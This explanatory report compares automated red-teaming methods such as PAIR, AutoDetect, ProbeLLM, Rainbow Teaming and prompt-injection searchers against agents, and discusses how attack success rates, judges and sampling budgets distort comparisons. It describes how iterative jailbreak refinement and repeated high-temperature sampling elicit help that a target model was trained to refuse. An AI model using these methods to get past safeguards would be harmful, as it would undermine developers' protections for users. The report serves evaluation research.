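# Comparing automated weakness-discovery methods that optimise different objectives

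## What are automated weakness-discovery methods, and what does each one optimise?

Automated weakness-discovery methods are programs that search for inputs that make an AI model fail. A failure may be a wrong answer to a maths problem, code that does not run, or help with a request that the model's developer trained it to refuse. Work on the last kind is usually called red teaming or jailbreaking. Searching by hand is possible but slow and expensive. Fixed benchmarks are no substitute, because they use the same questions to rank every model, whereas a search method chooses each question based on one model's answers so far.

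Nearly all these methods run the same loop. A generator, usually a large language model, writes a test input, and the target, the model being tested, responds. A judge (a person, a simple program or another language model) decides whether the response counts as a failure, and the generator uses that verdict to write its next input. The loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it. Methods that share this loop can still differ in which verdicts count as progress and what makes the search stop, and those two choices largely determine what each method finds.

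*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes a harmless example. Its generator produced a question about finding angle C in a triangle whose sides a, b and c measure 7, 24 and 25. C is a right angle, since 49 + 576 = 625, but the target, Mistral Large, gave about 82.82 degrees. Putting that question to the target once is an attempt, and the question is a failure case because the answer was wrong. If someone had set out beforehand to make the target get an angle wrong, that would have been the goal.

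The same model scored above 90% on standard sets of word problems, but it and other models often made mistakes on problems involving angles. This recurring pattern may point to a failure mode, which is a group of failure cases that share a cause. "Wrong on angles" is strictly a topic because it doesn't name a cause. "Rounds an intermediate value too early" would be a failure mode, and it could also produce errors in questions about percentages.

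### One run, three numbers

Attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of goals on which a method succeeds, given a stated number of attempts and a stated judge, because both affect the rate. Error rate is the fraction of all generated test inputs on which the target fails. Coverage is the number or share of defined failure modes, or other defined categories, in which the method found at least one failure.

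Suppose a method has five goals, each to elicit a wrong answer on a different kind of school arithmetic problem, and makes ten attempts at each goal.

| Goal: a wrong answer about | Attempts | Failures | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| angles | 10 | 9 | rounds too early |
| percentages | 10 | 1 | rounds too early |
| fractions | 10 | 1 | rounds too early |
| dates | 10 | 1 | forgets leap years |
| unit conversion | 10 | 0 | none |

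The method reached four of its five goals, so the ASR is 80%. The target failed on 12 of 50 inputs, an error rate of 24%. If the evaluator had listed six possible failure modes in advance, the run would have found two of them, and coverage would be 33%.

With the same target and questions, suppose only the stopping rule changes, so that the method leaves a goal after its first failure. If the first angle question fails, and the single failures on percentages, fractions and dates each come at the tenth attempt, the method makes 41 attempts and records 4 failures. ASR is still 80% and coverage still 33%, but the error rate drops from 24% to just under 10%.

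### Three designs

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the purest example of a method built for ASR. PAIR is given one goal, a description of a single behaviour that the target should refuse, and searches for one input whose response the judge marks as a success. After each failure, the generator receives the input, the response and the verdict, and revises the input. The search stops at the first success and returns that input, or returns nothing if it runs out of steps. In the original experiments, PAIR ran 30 parallel streams of at most three steps each, so it used at most 90 queries per goal.

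Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on 100 behaviours and measured the percentage on which it succeeded and the average number of queries per success. PAIR succeeded on 88% of behaviours against the open model Vicuna, with an average of 10 queries, and on 4% against Llama-2, with an average of 56. The query average excludes behaviours on which PAIR failed, so a low average does not mean that a model is easy to attack. PAIR averaged 13.7 queries per success on Claude-1 and 23.7 on GPT-4, but it succeeded on only 3% of behaviours with Claude-1, compared with 48% with GPT-4.

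PAIR's objective doesn't reward succeeding again on the same goal, or succeeding in a different way. This is not a problem when the aim is to reach a given goal efficiently, and researchers still use PAIR for that purpose. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) describes an experiment that used PAIR as the standard refinement stage for test inputs written under 45 different sets of instructions.

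AutoDetect starts from something much looser. Its input is the name and description of a task, such as high-school mathematics, with no particular failure in mind. Three language-model agents then divide the work:

- The Examiner breaks the task into categories and each category into specific test points, at most six to a subcategory in the original set-up.
- The Questioner writes five seed questions for a point and then searches for ten more steps. At each step it sees earlier questions with their scores and tries to write one on which the target will score lower.
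- The Assessor reads the low-scoring cases and proposes a new test point that they seem to reveal. The Examiner admits the point if it belongs to the task and differs enough from the existing ones.

The method thus turns failures into new topics and writes harder questions on them. The search in a category ends when no test points remain, and the output is the set of questions on which the target failed. Cheng and colleagues do not define a single function that the whole system maximises. Within a test point, the search favours questions on which the target scores low, and the taxonomy broadens the range of topics. Because the Assessor adapts to the target, this range differs between models. Among role-play tasks, it added humorous and financial scenarios for Llama-2-7B, and poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5.

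Their main measure is the "identification success rate", the share of all responses that the judge scores at three or below out of ten. Despite the name, this is an error rate and not an attack success rate (ASR), because the denominator is questions. It averaged 31.0% for Claude-3-Sonnet and 69.0% for Llama-2-7B. In three runs on Llama-2-7B, the rate for instruction-following stayed between 43% and 48%, but the problems found differed between runs. A stable error rate is therefore weak evidence that a search has found all of a model's weaknesses.

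ProbeLLM is the only one of the three whose stated objective mentions failure modes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, take as input a target and a set of seed questions, drawn from an existing benchmark or supplied by the user. They restrict the search to questions with a checkable reference answer. As an example of what such a search should maximise within a fixed budget, they offer

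$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min(n_k, m)$$

where $K$ is the number of failure modes found, $n_k$ the number of failure cases in mode $k$, and $m$ a cap on how many cases per mode earn credit. With a cap of three, the twelve failures in the table above score only 4, since eleven of them share one mode and earn 3, and the leap-year failure adds 1. Twelve failures spread evenly over four modes would score 12.

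The search itself does not compute $U$. Huang and colleagues say that it is difficult to optimise directly and that it informed the design. What they run is a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that grows a tree of options and spends more trials on the promising branches. Each node is a question the target has already answered. The rule for choosing where to go next adds two terms:

$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

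Here $\hat{p}(v)$ is the share of new questions generated from node $v$ that made the target fail. $N(v)$ counts the visits to $v$, and $N(u)$ counts the visits to its parent. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is large for rarely visited branches, so the search favours these as well as branches that have produced failures.

The same rule chooses between two ways of writing the next question. In the broad regime, Macro, the system groups the questions asked so far, shows the generator one example from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. In the local regime, Micro, the generator makes small changes to an existing question, such as swapping a name or an attribute, to see whether the failure recurs. Neither term in the rule measures the number of failure modes. The Macro instructions encourage variety by asking for new topics, which is a proxy for finding new causes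 of failure.

ProbeLLM stops searching when it has used up its budget of simulations (100 for each of five seed benchmarks in the experiments) or collected a target number of failures. It then groups these failures into modes. It first turns each failure, together with a description of the error, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A clustering algorithm finds the dense groups and sets outliers aside as noise. For each larger group, a language model receives some typical failures and some borderline ones, with the borderline ones paired with similar questions that the target answered correctly. The model then writes a short description of what goes wrong. ProbeLLM outputs these descriptions and the pool of failures behind them.

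### Filling a grid

Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the objective. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced one such method, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, for problems such as robot design. The user picks a few features, such as height and weight, and divides them into a grid. The algorithm keeps the best solution found so far in each cell, here the fastest robot of that height and weight. It repeatedly alters one of these solutions and keeps the result if its cell is empty or holds a worse one. The user may stop the search after a set time, after a set amount of computation or once enough cells are full, and gets the whole map, possibly with gaps where no solution can exist. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Rainbow Teaming*. One of their grids sorts trivia questions by topic, question word and length,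 and for each cell the search looks for a question that the target model gets wrong.

Samvelyan and colleagues compute attack success rate (ASR) over the inputs left in the grid at the end, so it is a share of cells rather than goals. Their coverage metric counts every cell that holds an input, even if the target answered that input correctly.

There is decent evidence that optimising for success conflicts with optimising for variety. Rainbow Teaming has a filter that rejects new inputs too similar to the one they came from. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of textual overlap among the inputs also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *DiveR-CT* that a generator that earns more reward for worse responses will settle on a narrow range of inputs that reliably earn high reward. They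 instead set a threshold beyond which a worse response earns no extra reward, and they also reward novelty.

A method's objective does not determine its result, though. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods with 15,000 queries each against Llama-3-8B. All five reached the maximum severity score. The share of grid cells filled ranged from 5% for random search to 63% for MAP-Elites, but PAIR filled 61% even though its design has no grid.

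### Who uses which output

Someone studying attacks or defences usually has a goal already and wants to know whether a method reaches it and how many queries it needs. They can learn this from PAIR's single successful input and its query count, but not from a catalogue of arithmetic slips.

Developers can repair a model by training it on its failures, but the method that produces the highest error rate does not always supply the best training data. Cheng and colleagues adapted PAIR and OPRO, a general-purpose prompt optimiser, to their own tasks and compared them with AutoDetect by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on what each method found. In instruction-following, the error rates were 73% for OPRO, 62% for PAIR and 57% for AutoDetect. The gains from training ran in the opposite order, with the model's score on a benchmark of checkable instructions rising from 32.3 to 34.8 with OPRO, 37.2 with PAIR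 and 42.5 with AutoDetect. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to OPRO and PAIR repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses. On the mathematics task, however, AutoDetect had both the highest error rate and the largest gains.

A repaired model should also be searched again for weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model on 1,200 inputs from Rainbow Teaming, which reduced the attack success rate on 300 held-out inputs from 92% to 0.3%. When they reran the whole search on the repaired model, the rate rose to 39%.

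All of these outputs are hard to use for estimating risk. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a real-world quantity, its estimand, which depends on a stated population of goals and a stated standard of success. A search for failures does not sample the questions that users ask. For example, ProbeLLM reached an error rate of 90% against Llama-3.1-8B when it started from a set of basic Python problems, but this does not show that the model gets 90% of Python questions wrong. Such rates may still rank models sensibly. Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.95 between their results for ten models and the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on model answers. But to estimate how often users will encounter a failure mode, an evaluator has to use the mode's description to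 count how often it occurs in a sample of real use.

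## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Researchers compute attack success rate (ASR) in so many ways that two published rates often estimate different things. This complicates comparison even when two methods both aim to raise ASR and so should be easier to compare than PAIR and ProbeLLM, which have different objectives.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose 65% of patients who receive a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those who receive the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is also making a claim about future patients and assuming that three-year survival is the right thing to compare, rather than side effects or cost. Now suppose the 65% refers to survival after two years and the 40% to survival after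 three. The comparison would be invalid, and enrolling more patients would not fix it, since a larger sample only helps to rule out chance.

They set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence. Each ASR must also be a valid measurement of its own estimand. To pin down what an estimand is, they propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

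- The success criterion is the true standard for deciding whether a response counts as a failure of the target. For breaches of a company's policy, it could be the ruling that an expert would give.
- The distribution of goals specifies which goals matter and how likely each one is to come up.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what resources the attacker has.

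The estimand is then the probability that the method succeeds on a goal drawn from that distribution. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they use a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of goals in place of the distribution. They must also choose how to turn several attempts at a goal into one verdict, and that choice alone can change the estimand.

### The best of 392 responses against one

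Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from the 2023 paper that introduced the attack method Generation Exploitation. The paper reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation on Llama 2 13B-Chat, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), another attack, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

The Generation Exploitation result is based on eight responses to each goal under each of 49 generation settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. The GCG result is based on a single response per goal, collected after 500 optimisation steps. Chouldechova's team found that having the judge pick the response instead makes only a modest difference, so Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is roughly the share of goals on which at least one of 392 responses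 succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 is the share on which a single response succeeds.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, this comes to 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt on every goal would therefore beat both published figures if it had 392 attempts.

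Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but the published comparison doesn't settle this. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the inputs GCG produces during its 500 steps and count a goal as reached if any of them succeeds.

Two ASRs measured with unequal numbers of attempts can still be ranked if the side with fewer attempts has the higher rate. Extra attempts can only raise this kind of ASR, so that side would also be ahead with equal attempts. Anthropic makes such a comparison between targets in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, using a fixed collection of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time. The conclusion that Opus 5 resists these attacks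 better is therefore sound. This reasoning doesn't help with Generation Exploitation and GCG, because the method with more attempts also had the higher rate.

Repeated sampling can produce a high attack success rate without any attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 attack methods, and sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B-Chat. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 2.0, which makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best method reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

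Chouldechova's team cautions against comparing 83% directly with 88% because it used a different judge from Chu's team, although it expects the two judges to agree on most responses. The result is still strong enough that anyone who introduces a new method and reports its best of 50 attempts should first show that it beats repeating the same request 50 times.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula holds for a single goal but can give the wrong ASR when $p$ is an average over many goals. Take 100 goals with an average success probability of 0.2. If the method always succeeds on 20 of them and never on the other 80, the ASR is 20% however many attempts it makes. If every goal has a probability of 0.2, the expected ASR is 20% with one attempt and more than 99.9% with 49.

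Real goals fall somewhere in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in which attackers tried to make an AI agent carry out five unauthorised tasks. Their average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. With 57% as the single-attempt rate, the formula gives almost exactly 100% for 25 attempts.

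Differences in difficulty also explain why temperature affects the single-attempt and multi-attempt ASRs of Generation Exploitation differently. The method's developers had reported that some generation settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per goal under each setting. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the ASR over 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Greater randomness lowered the success probability of many goals but raised that of others slightly above zero, and even a small probability can make at least one success likely over 49 attempts. A goal with $p = 0.05$ succeeds at least once 92% of the time.

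Which of two methods has the higher success rate can therefore depend on the number of attempts, even with the same target, goals and judge. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with GPT-4.1-mini in which one method had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts.

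Feng and colleagues model the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for describing probabilities. Under this model, the share of goals still unreached after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many goals are close to impossible. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of unreached goals to about 40% of what it was. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler baseline. An evaluator who can't make that many attempts can at least estimate whether two ASR curves are likely to cross.

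### Other quantities with the same name

Some reports also use "attack success rate" for the share of individual attempts that succeed, which is an error rate. Anthropic publishes both versions. In one coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios (33%).

The two versions can rank the same settings in opposite orders. In a test of Claude Opus 4.8 operating a computer, 7.14% of attempts succeeded when the model used extended thinking and 6.21% when it did not. Yet the attacker broke 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking on and 9 with it off. A gap of two scenarios out of 14 could easily be chance, but the two rates can differ in this way because repeated success in the same few scenarios raises the share of attempts that succeed without raising the share of scenarios broken.

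*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, which counts a goal only if all $k$ attempts at it succeed. This rate falls as $k$ grows. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$, ten attempts produce at least one success 99.9% of the time and ten successes 0.1% of the time. Someone who wants a reliable attack might reasonably prefer the strict definition, but the resulting rate can't be meaningfully compared with an ordinary ASR.

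Researchers must also choose which of a method's settings to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on 100 goals against Mistral-7B, using nine combinations of instruction template and number of rounds. The best combination had an ASR of 69%, the average over all nine was 39.7%, and for 88% of the goals at least one combination succeeded. The 69% is slightly inflated because it is the highest of nine results on the same goals. Reaching 88% took several times as many attempts as running any single combination. Maple and colleagues complain that papers introducing a new attack often benchmark it against a single configuration of an older one. If the new attack is reported at its best setting and the old one at an arbitrary setting, this compares a maximum with something closer to an average.

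### Measuring the right quantity badly

Two evaluators can agree on an estimand and still mismeasure it if their list of goals is flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests from the political activities category of Chu's list against OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Repeated sampling reached 83% on the same list, so some of those successes were probably answers that a safe model could give. Because every method tested on the list faces this defect, their rates may still be comparable with each other, but they are poor measures of how often a method obtains harmful help.

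Errors by the judge are harder to spot, because they can differ between the two sides of a comparison. Let $a$ be the true success probability. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful responses that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per goal, a success verdict can arise in two ways. Either the response is a real success, with probability $a$, and the judge recognises it, or it is not, with probability $1-a$, and the judge makes a mistake. Adding the two gives

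$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \cdot a + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable targets ($a = 0.5$) and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASR is still 0.46 for one target and 0.60 for the other. The error rates below produce these figures.

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
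| Target B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

On target A the judge misses more real successes, and on target B it raises more false alarms. Its overall accuracy hides the difference.

The same arithmetic applies to two methods against one target, so using one judge for both does not guarantee a fair comparison. Some attack methods produce garbled inputs, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that these draw more of the confused, off-topic responses that judges wrongly score as successes. They also cite a study in which changing the judge reversed the order of two targets. The ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

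If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true probability:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for target A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for target B. The correction comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language-model judges, using a sample with known correct labels to estimate the two error rates.

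*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses the limits of this correction. When the judge is weak, the denominator is small and the estimate is unstable. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of 0.02 in the observed rate becomes an error of 0.2 in the estimate. Reusing one set of human labels for several targets also requires the judge to make the same errors on all of them, which it doesn't in the example above. An evaluator would need labels for each target and each method, which is expensive.

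The more attempts an attack gets at each goal, the more a judge's false positives can inflate its success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, consider a judge that wrongly passes 1% of unsuccessful responses. If its errors are independent and it scores 50 responses per goal, it will report success on about 39.5% of goals even when the target never fails. With 392 responses per goal, the figure would be 98%. Real errors tend to cluster on certain goals, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Still, a judge that looks reliable on single responses may be unreliable when it scores hundreds per goal and a single pass counts as success.

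### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much these choices matter in practice. They ran eight attack methods on 50 requests against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, which makes 150 cases for each method, and used three judges:

- A keyword matcher counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list.
- A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, assigns a risk score.
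- The language model Qwen3-30B follows written instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, to rate whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

One family of attacks scored 96.0% with the keyword matcher, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. It ranked first of the eight with the first two judges and last with Qwen3-30B. The researchers read its 50 selected responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only restated the request. The keyword matcher counts these as successes because they contain no refusal. The 96.0% may be accurate if success means avoiding a refusal, but nearly all of those successes appear to be false positives if it means obtaining useful help. Many papers don't define success precisely enough for a reader to know which meaning they use.

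The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict. The classifier gave a method called DeepInception a success rate of 0%, while Qwen3-30B gave it 37.3%. PAIR scored higher than GCG with the keyword matcher (91% to 66%) but lower with Qwen3-30B (21% to 27%). The gap with Qwen3-30B is small, and the two methods had different budgets.

In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests without using any attack method. They sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. All three judges had found no successes when the model answered each request once. After 100 responses, the ASR was 100% with the keyword matcher, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put it at about 42%. This supports the finding that repetition alone is a strong baseline, but its strength depends heavily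 on the judge. The earlier figure of 83% might have been much lower under a judge that required specific and convincing answers.

Changing the number of responses allowed per goal also reversed a ranking. With Vicuna as the target and Qwen3-30B as the judge, DeepInception had one response per goal and scored 32%. A method that repeatedly rewrites its input ran five parallel streams of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. The researchers then allowed both methods at most five responses per goal, which left the rewriting method with a single stream. DeepInception's score rose to 66%, and the rewriting method's fell to 16%.

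With 50 goals, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so swings this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their runs and do not claim statistical significance. All three targets are small, and two date from 2023, so the percentages may not carry over to current frontier models. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels in this setting, and some attacks, including PAIR, also used Qwen3-30B to generate or select inputs.

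Another weakness of the reversal is that the researchers changed two things about the rewriting method at once. They cut its possible responses from 25 to five and its starting points from five to one, and either cut could account for much of the fall. Running five streams of one round each would help to separate the two effects, because it would keep all five starting points while allowing only five responses.

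## Why can no single score rank methods with different objectives?

Two methods may have no overall order even when every reported rate is an accurate estimate of a clearly stated quantity. One method can score higher on success while the other scores higher on variety, and better measurement can't settle which is better overall because both results are already correct.

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Anyone who cares only about those measures can then choose the dominant method, whatever weight they give each one. If one method finds more failures and the other finds more failure modes, neither dominates. The methods that no other method dominates form the trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier. Switching between two methods on the frontier with different results always means doing worse on at least one measure.

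### A worked example

Two methods each make 100 attempts on the same target. Method A finds 60 failures, 30 in each of two failure modes. Method B finds 30 failures across eight modes, split 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A has twice B's error rate but finds a quarter as many modes, so neither is better on both measures and both are on the frontier.

ProbeLLM's utility $U$ combines these results into one number, counting at most $m$ failures in each mode. The scores depend on $m$ as follows.

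| Cap $m$ | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 6 | 21 | B |
| 5 | 10 | 29 | B |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | B |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | tie |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | A |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | A |

None of B's modes contains more than six failures, so B's score stays at 30 once the cap $m$ reaches six. A's score is $2m$ until the cap reaches 30, so it equals B's at $m = 15$. B leads at lower caps and A leads at higher ones.

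With a cap of 1, $U$ counts modes, and with a cap of 30 or more it counts A's and B's failures. Choosing a cap in between means deciding how many examples of the same failure mode are worth having. A developer who needs three examples to find a bug's cause would set $m$ to 3 and prefer B by 21 to 6. A developer who plans to retrain the model and expects up to 25 examples of each mode to be useful would prefer A by 50 to 30. Neither developer can work out which cap to use from the 200 attempts. Huang and colleagues leave $m$ open when they propose $U$.

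### Where the weights come from

A simpler score would add the number of failures to $\lambda$ times the number of modes, where $\lambda$ is the number of extra failures that one extra mode is worth. A then scores $60 + 2\lambda$ and B scores $30 + 8\lambda$, so they are equal at $\lambda = 5$. B is better for anyone who would give up more than five repeated failures to learn of one new mode.

Giving both measures equal weight still involves this choice. Suppose the evaluator averages the error rate with coverage of a list of possible failure modes. If the list has 10 modes, A averages 40% (60% error rate, 20% coverage) and B averages 55% (30% error rate, 80% coverage). If the list has 40 modes, coverage falls to 5% for A and 20% for B, and A now leads by 32.5% to 25%. Each method found the same failures in both cases, but the ranking reversed because each mode found adds less to the average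 when the list is longer.

The form of the score matters as well as the weights. Another method, C, might find 40 failures, ten in each of four modes. It finds more modes than A and more failures than B, so neither dominates it. Under the simple sum, C beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 10 and beats B only if $\lambda$ is below 2.5, so no value of $\lambda$ puts it first. Under $U$ with a cap of 10, C comes first with 40 points, ahead of B with 30 and A with 20. An evaluator who tried every weight in the sum would wrongly conclude that nobody has a reason to choose C.

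Both scores also treat all failure modes as equally important. If one of A's two modes were the disclosure of private data and all eight of B's were arithmetic slips, most developers would prefer A at any cap. An evaluator could weight each mode by its severity, but would then have to choose the severities too.

A person with a definite purpose can still rank the methods. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) prioritises coverage of risk categories for discovering risks, variety of topics for producing safety training data, and resemblance to real users' inputs for estimating how often a product breaks its rules in live use. The second pairing fits the earlier result that AutoDetect had the lowest error rate on instruction-following but supplied the most useful training data.

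The purpose doesn't have to determine the weights exactly. In the worked example, it is enough to know whether more than 15 examples of one mode would be useful, and many developers could answer that without being able to defend a particular cap. Readers can work out this break-even point if a report gives the failures in each mode, but not if it gives only a combined score, because either method could have produced a score of 30 at $m = 15$.

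### Measured trade-offs

If one method usually dominated in practice, the choice of weights would rarely matter. The most direct way to test whether one does is to run one system with two search strategies, keeping the generator and target the same. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) did this with AutoPI, a system that searches for prompt injections against AI agents. It works from a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques.

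Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The Seed-Exploit strategy starts with one fixed injection from the benchmark and keeps rewriting it. The Full strategy starts with the same injection, then tries each of the 132 sub-techniques once and reworks each failed attempt up to three times, for a maximum of 529 attempts per scenario. Both strategies move on from a scenario after their first success.

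On about 950 scenarios from the benchmark AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target and at most 529 attempts at each scenario, Seed-Exploit broke 67.0% and Full broke 42.9%. That gap of 24 percentage points is far too large to be chance over this many scenarios. But Seed-Exploit's successes covered only 20 of the 34 techniques, while Full's covered 31, so neither strategy is better on both measures. The techniques describe how an input is built, and several of them may exploit the same underlying weakness. The result therefore shows a trade-off between success and variety of inputs. The trade-off between success and variety of failure modes may be larger or smaller.

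The conflict remained with more attempts. Seed-Exploit had found all 20 of its techniques by attempt 100, and later attempts added successes but no new techniques. Full had found 24 techniques by attempt 100 and found seven more later.

The conflict depended on a good starting point. AgentDojo's fixed injection breaks about 10% of its scenarios by itself, but when Damianakis and Psounis reused it on another benchmark, IPI Arena, it broke none of the 41 scenarios. Full was then slightly ahead of Seed-Exploit on both measures. With the same 529 attempts, Full broke 14 scenarios and Seed-Exploit broke 12, and Full's successes covered four of the six broad classes of technique, against three for Seed-Exploit.

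They also ran methods by other researchers on AgentDojo. Climbing the Hill trains its generator with reinforcement learning before the attack, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance. The table shows each method's longest run against Qwen3.6-35B. "Sweep only" refers to the first 133 attempts of Full.

| Method | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered | Dominated by |
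|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 | none |
| Seed-Exploit | 601 | 68.2% | 20 | Climbing the Hill |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 | none |
| Full | 529 | 42.9% | 31 | none |
| Sweep only | 133 | 24.4% | 26 | Full |

Three methods are on the frontier, but PIMiner is there only because it covered one more technique than Climbing the Hill. Some successes went unlabelled, including about 10% of PIMiner's, so a difference of one technique means little.

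Whether Seed-Exploit is on the frontier depends on what the evaluator measures. Climbing the Hill dominates it on the two measures in the table, but Seed-Exploit needs no training, so it returns to the frontier if the evaluator adds the amount of training required as a third measure. Adding measures tends to make dominance rarer, because a method that is behind on the existing measures may be ahead on a new one.

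*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict between two parts of one system, which also searches for prompt injections. The Explore component looks for new kinds of harm and new places where an injection could enter, while the Exploit component turns near misses into successful attacks and extends attacks that have already worked. The paper counts each distinct combination of harmful consequence, injection method and point of entry that succeeds at least once as a "unique vulnerability". Its "attack success rate" (ASR) is the share of executed tests that succeed, which this report calls an error rate.

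| Search | Error rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit alone had the higher error rate, but Explore alone found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. Exploit found fewer partly because, when run alone, it could work only on candidates from an initial analysis of the agent.

The combined search dominates both of its parts, so even when two methods trade off against each other, a third can beat both. However, the comparison may favour the combined search. In a full run, each component proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds. If a component kept that quota when it ran alone, the combined search had up to twice as many tests. That could explain some of the extra vulnerabilities, but would less easily explain the higher error rate.

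The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. He and colleagues ran ASPIRE against agents protected by each of three defences. PI-Guard lowered the error rate most on both benchmarks, from 52.4% to 42.0% on the first and from 37.8% to 29.8% on the second. But MELON left the fewest unique vulnerabilities, reducing the count from 96 to 78, compared with 84 for PI-Guard, though this gap is small and could be due to chance. MELON lowered the error rate on the first benchmark only to 51.0%, so by that measure alone it would seem to do almost nothing.

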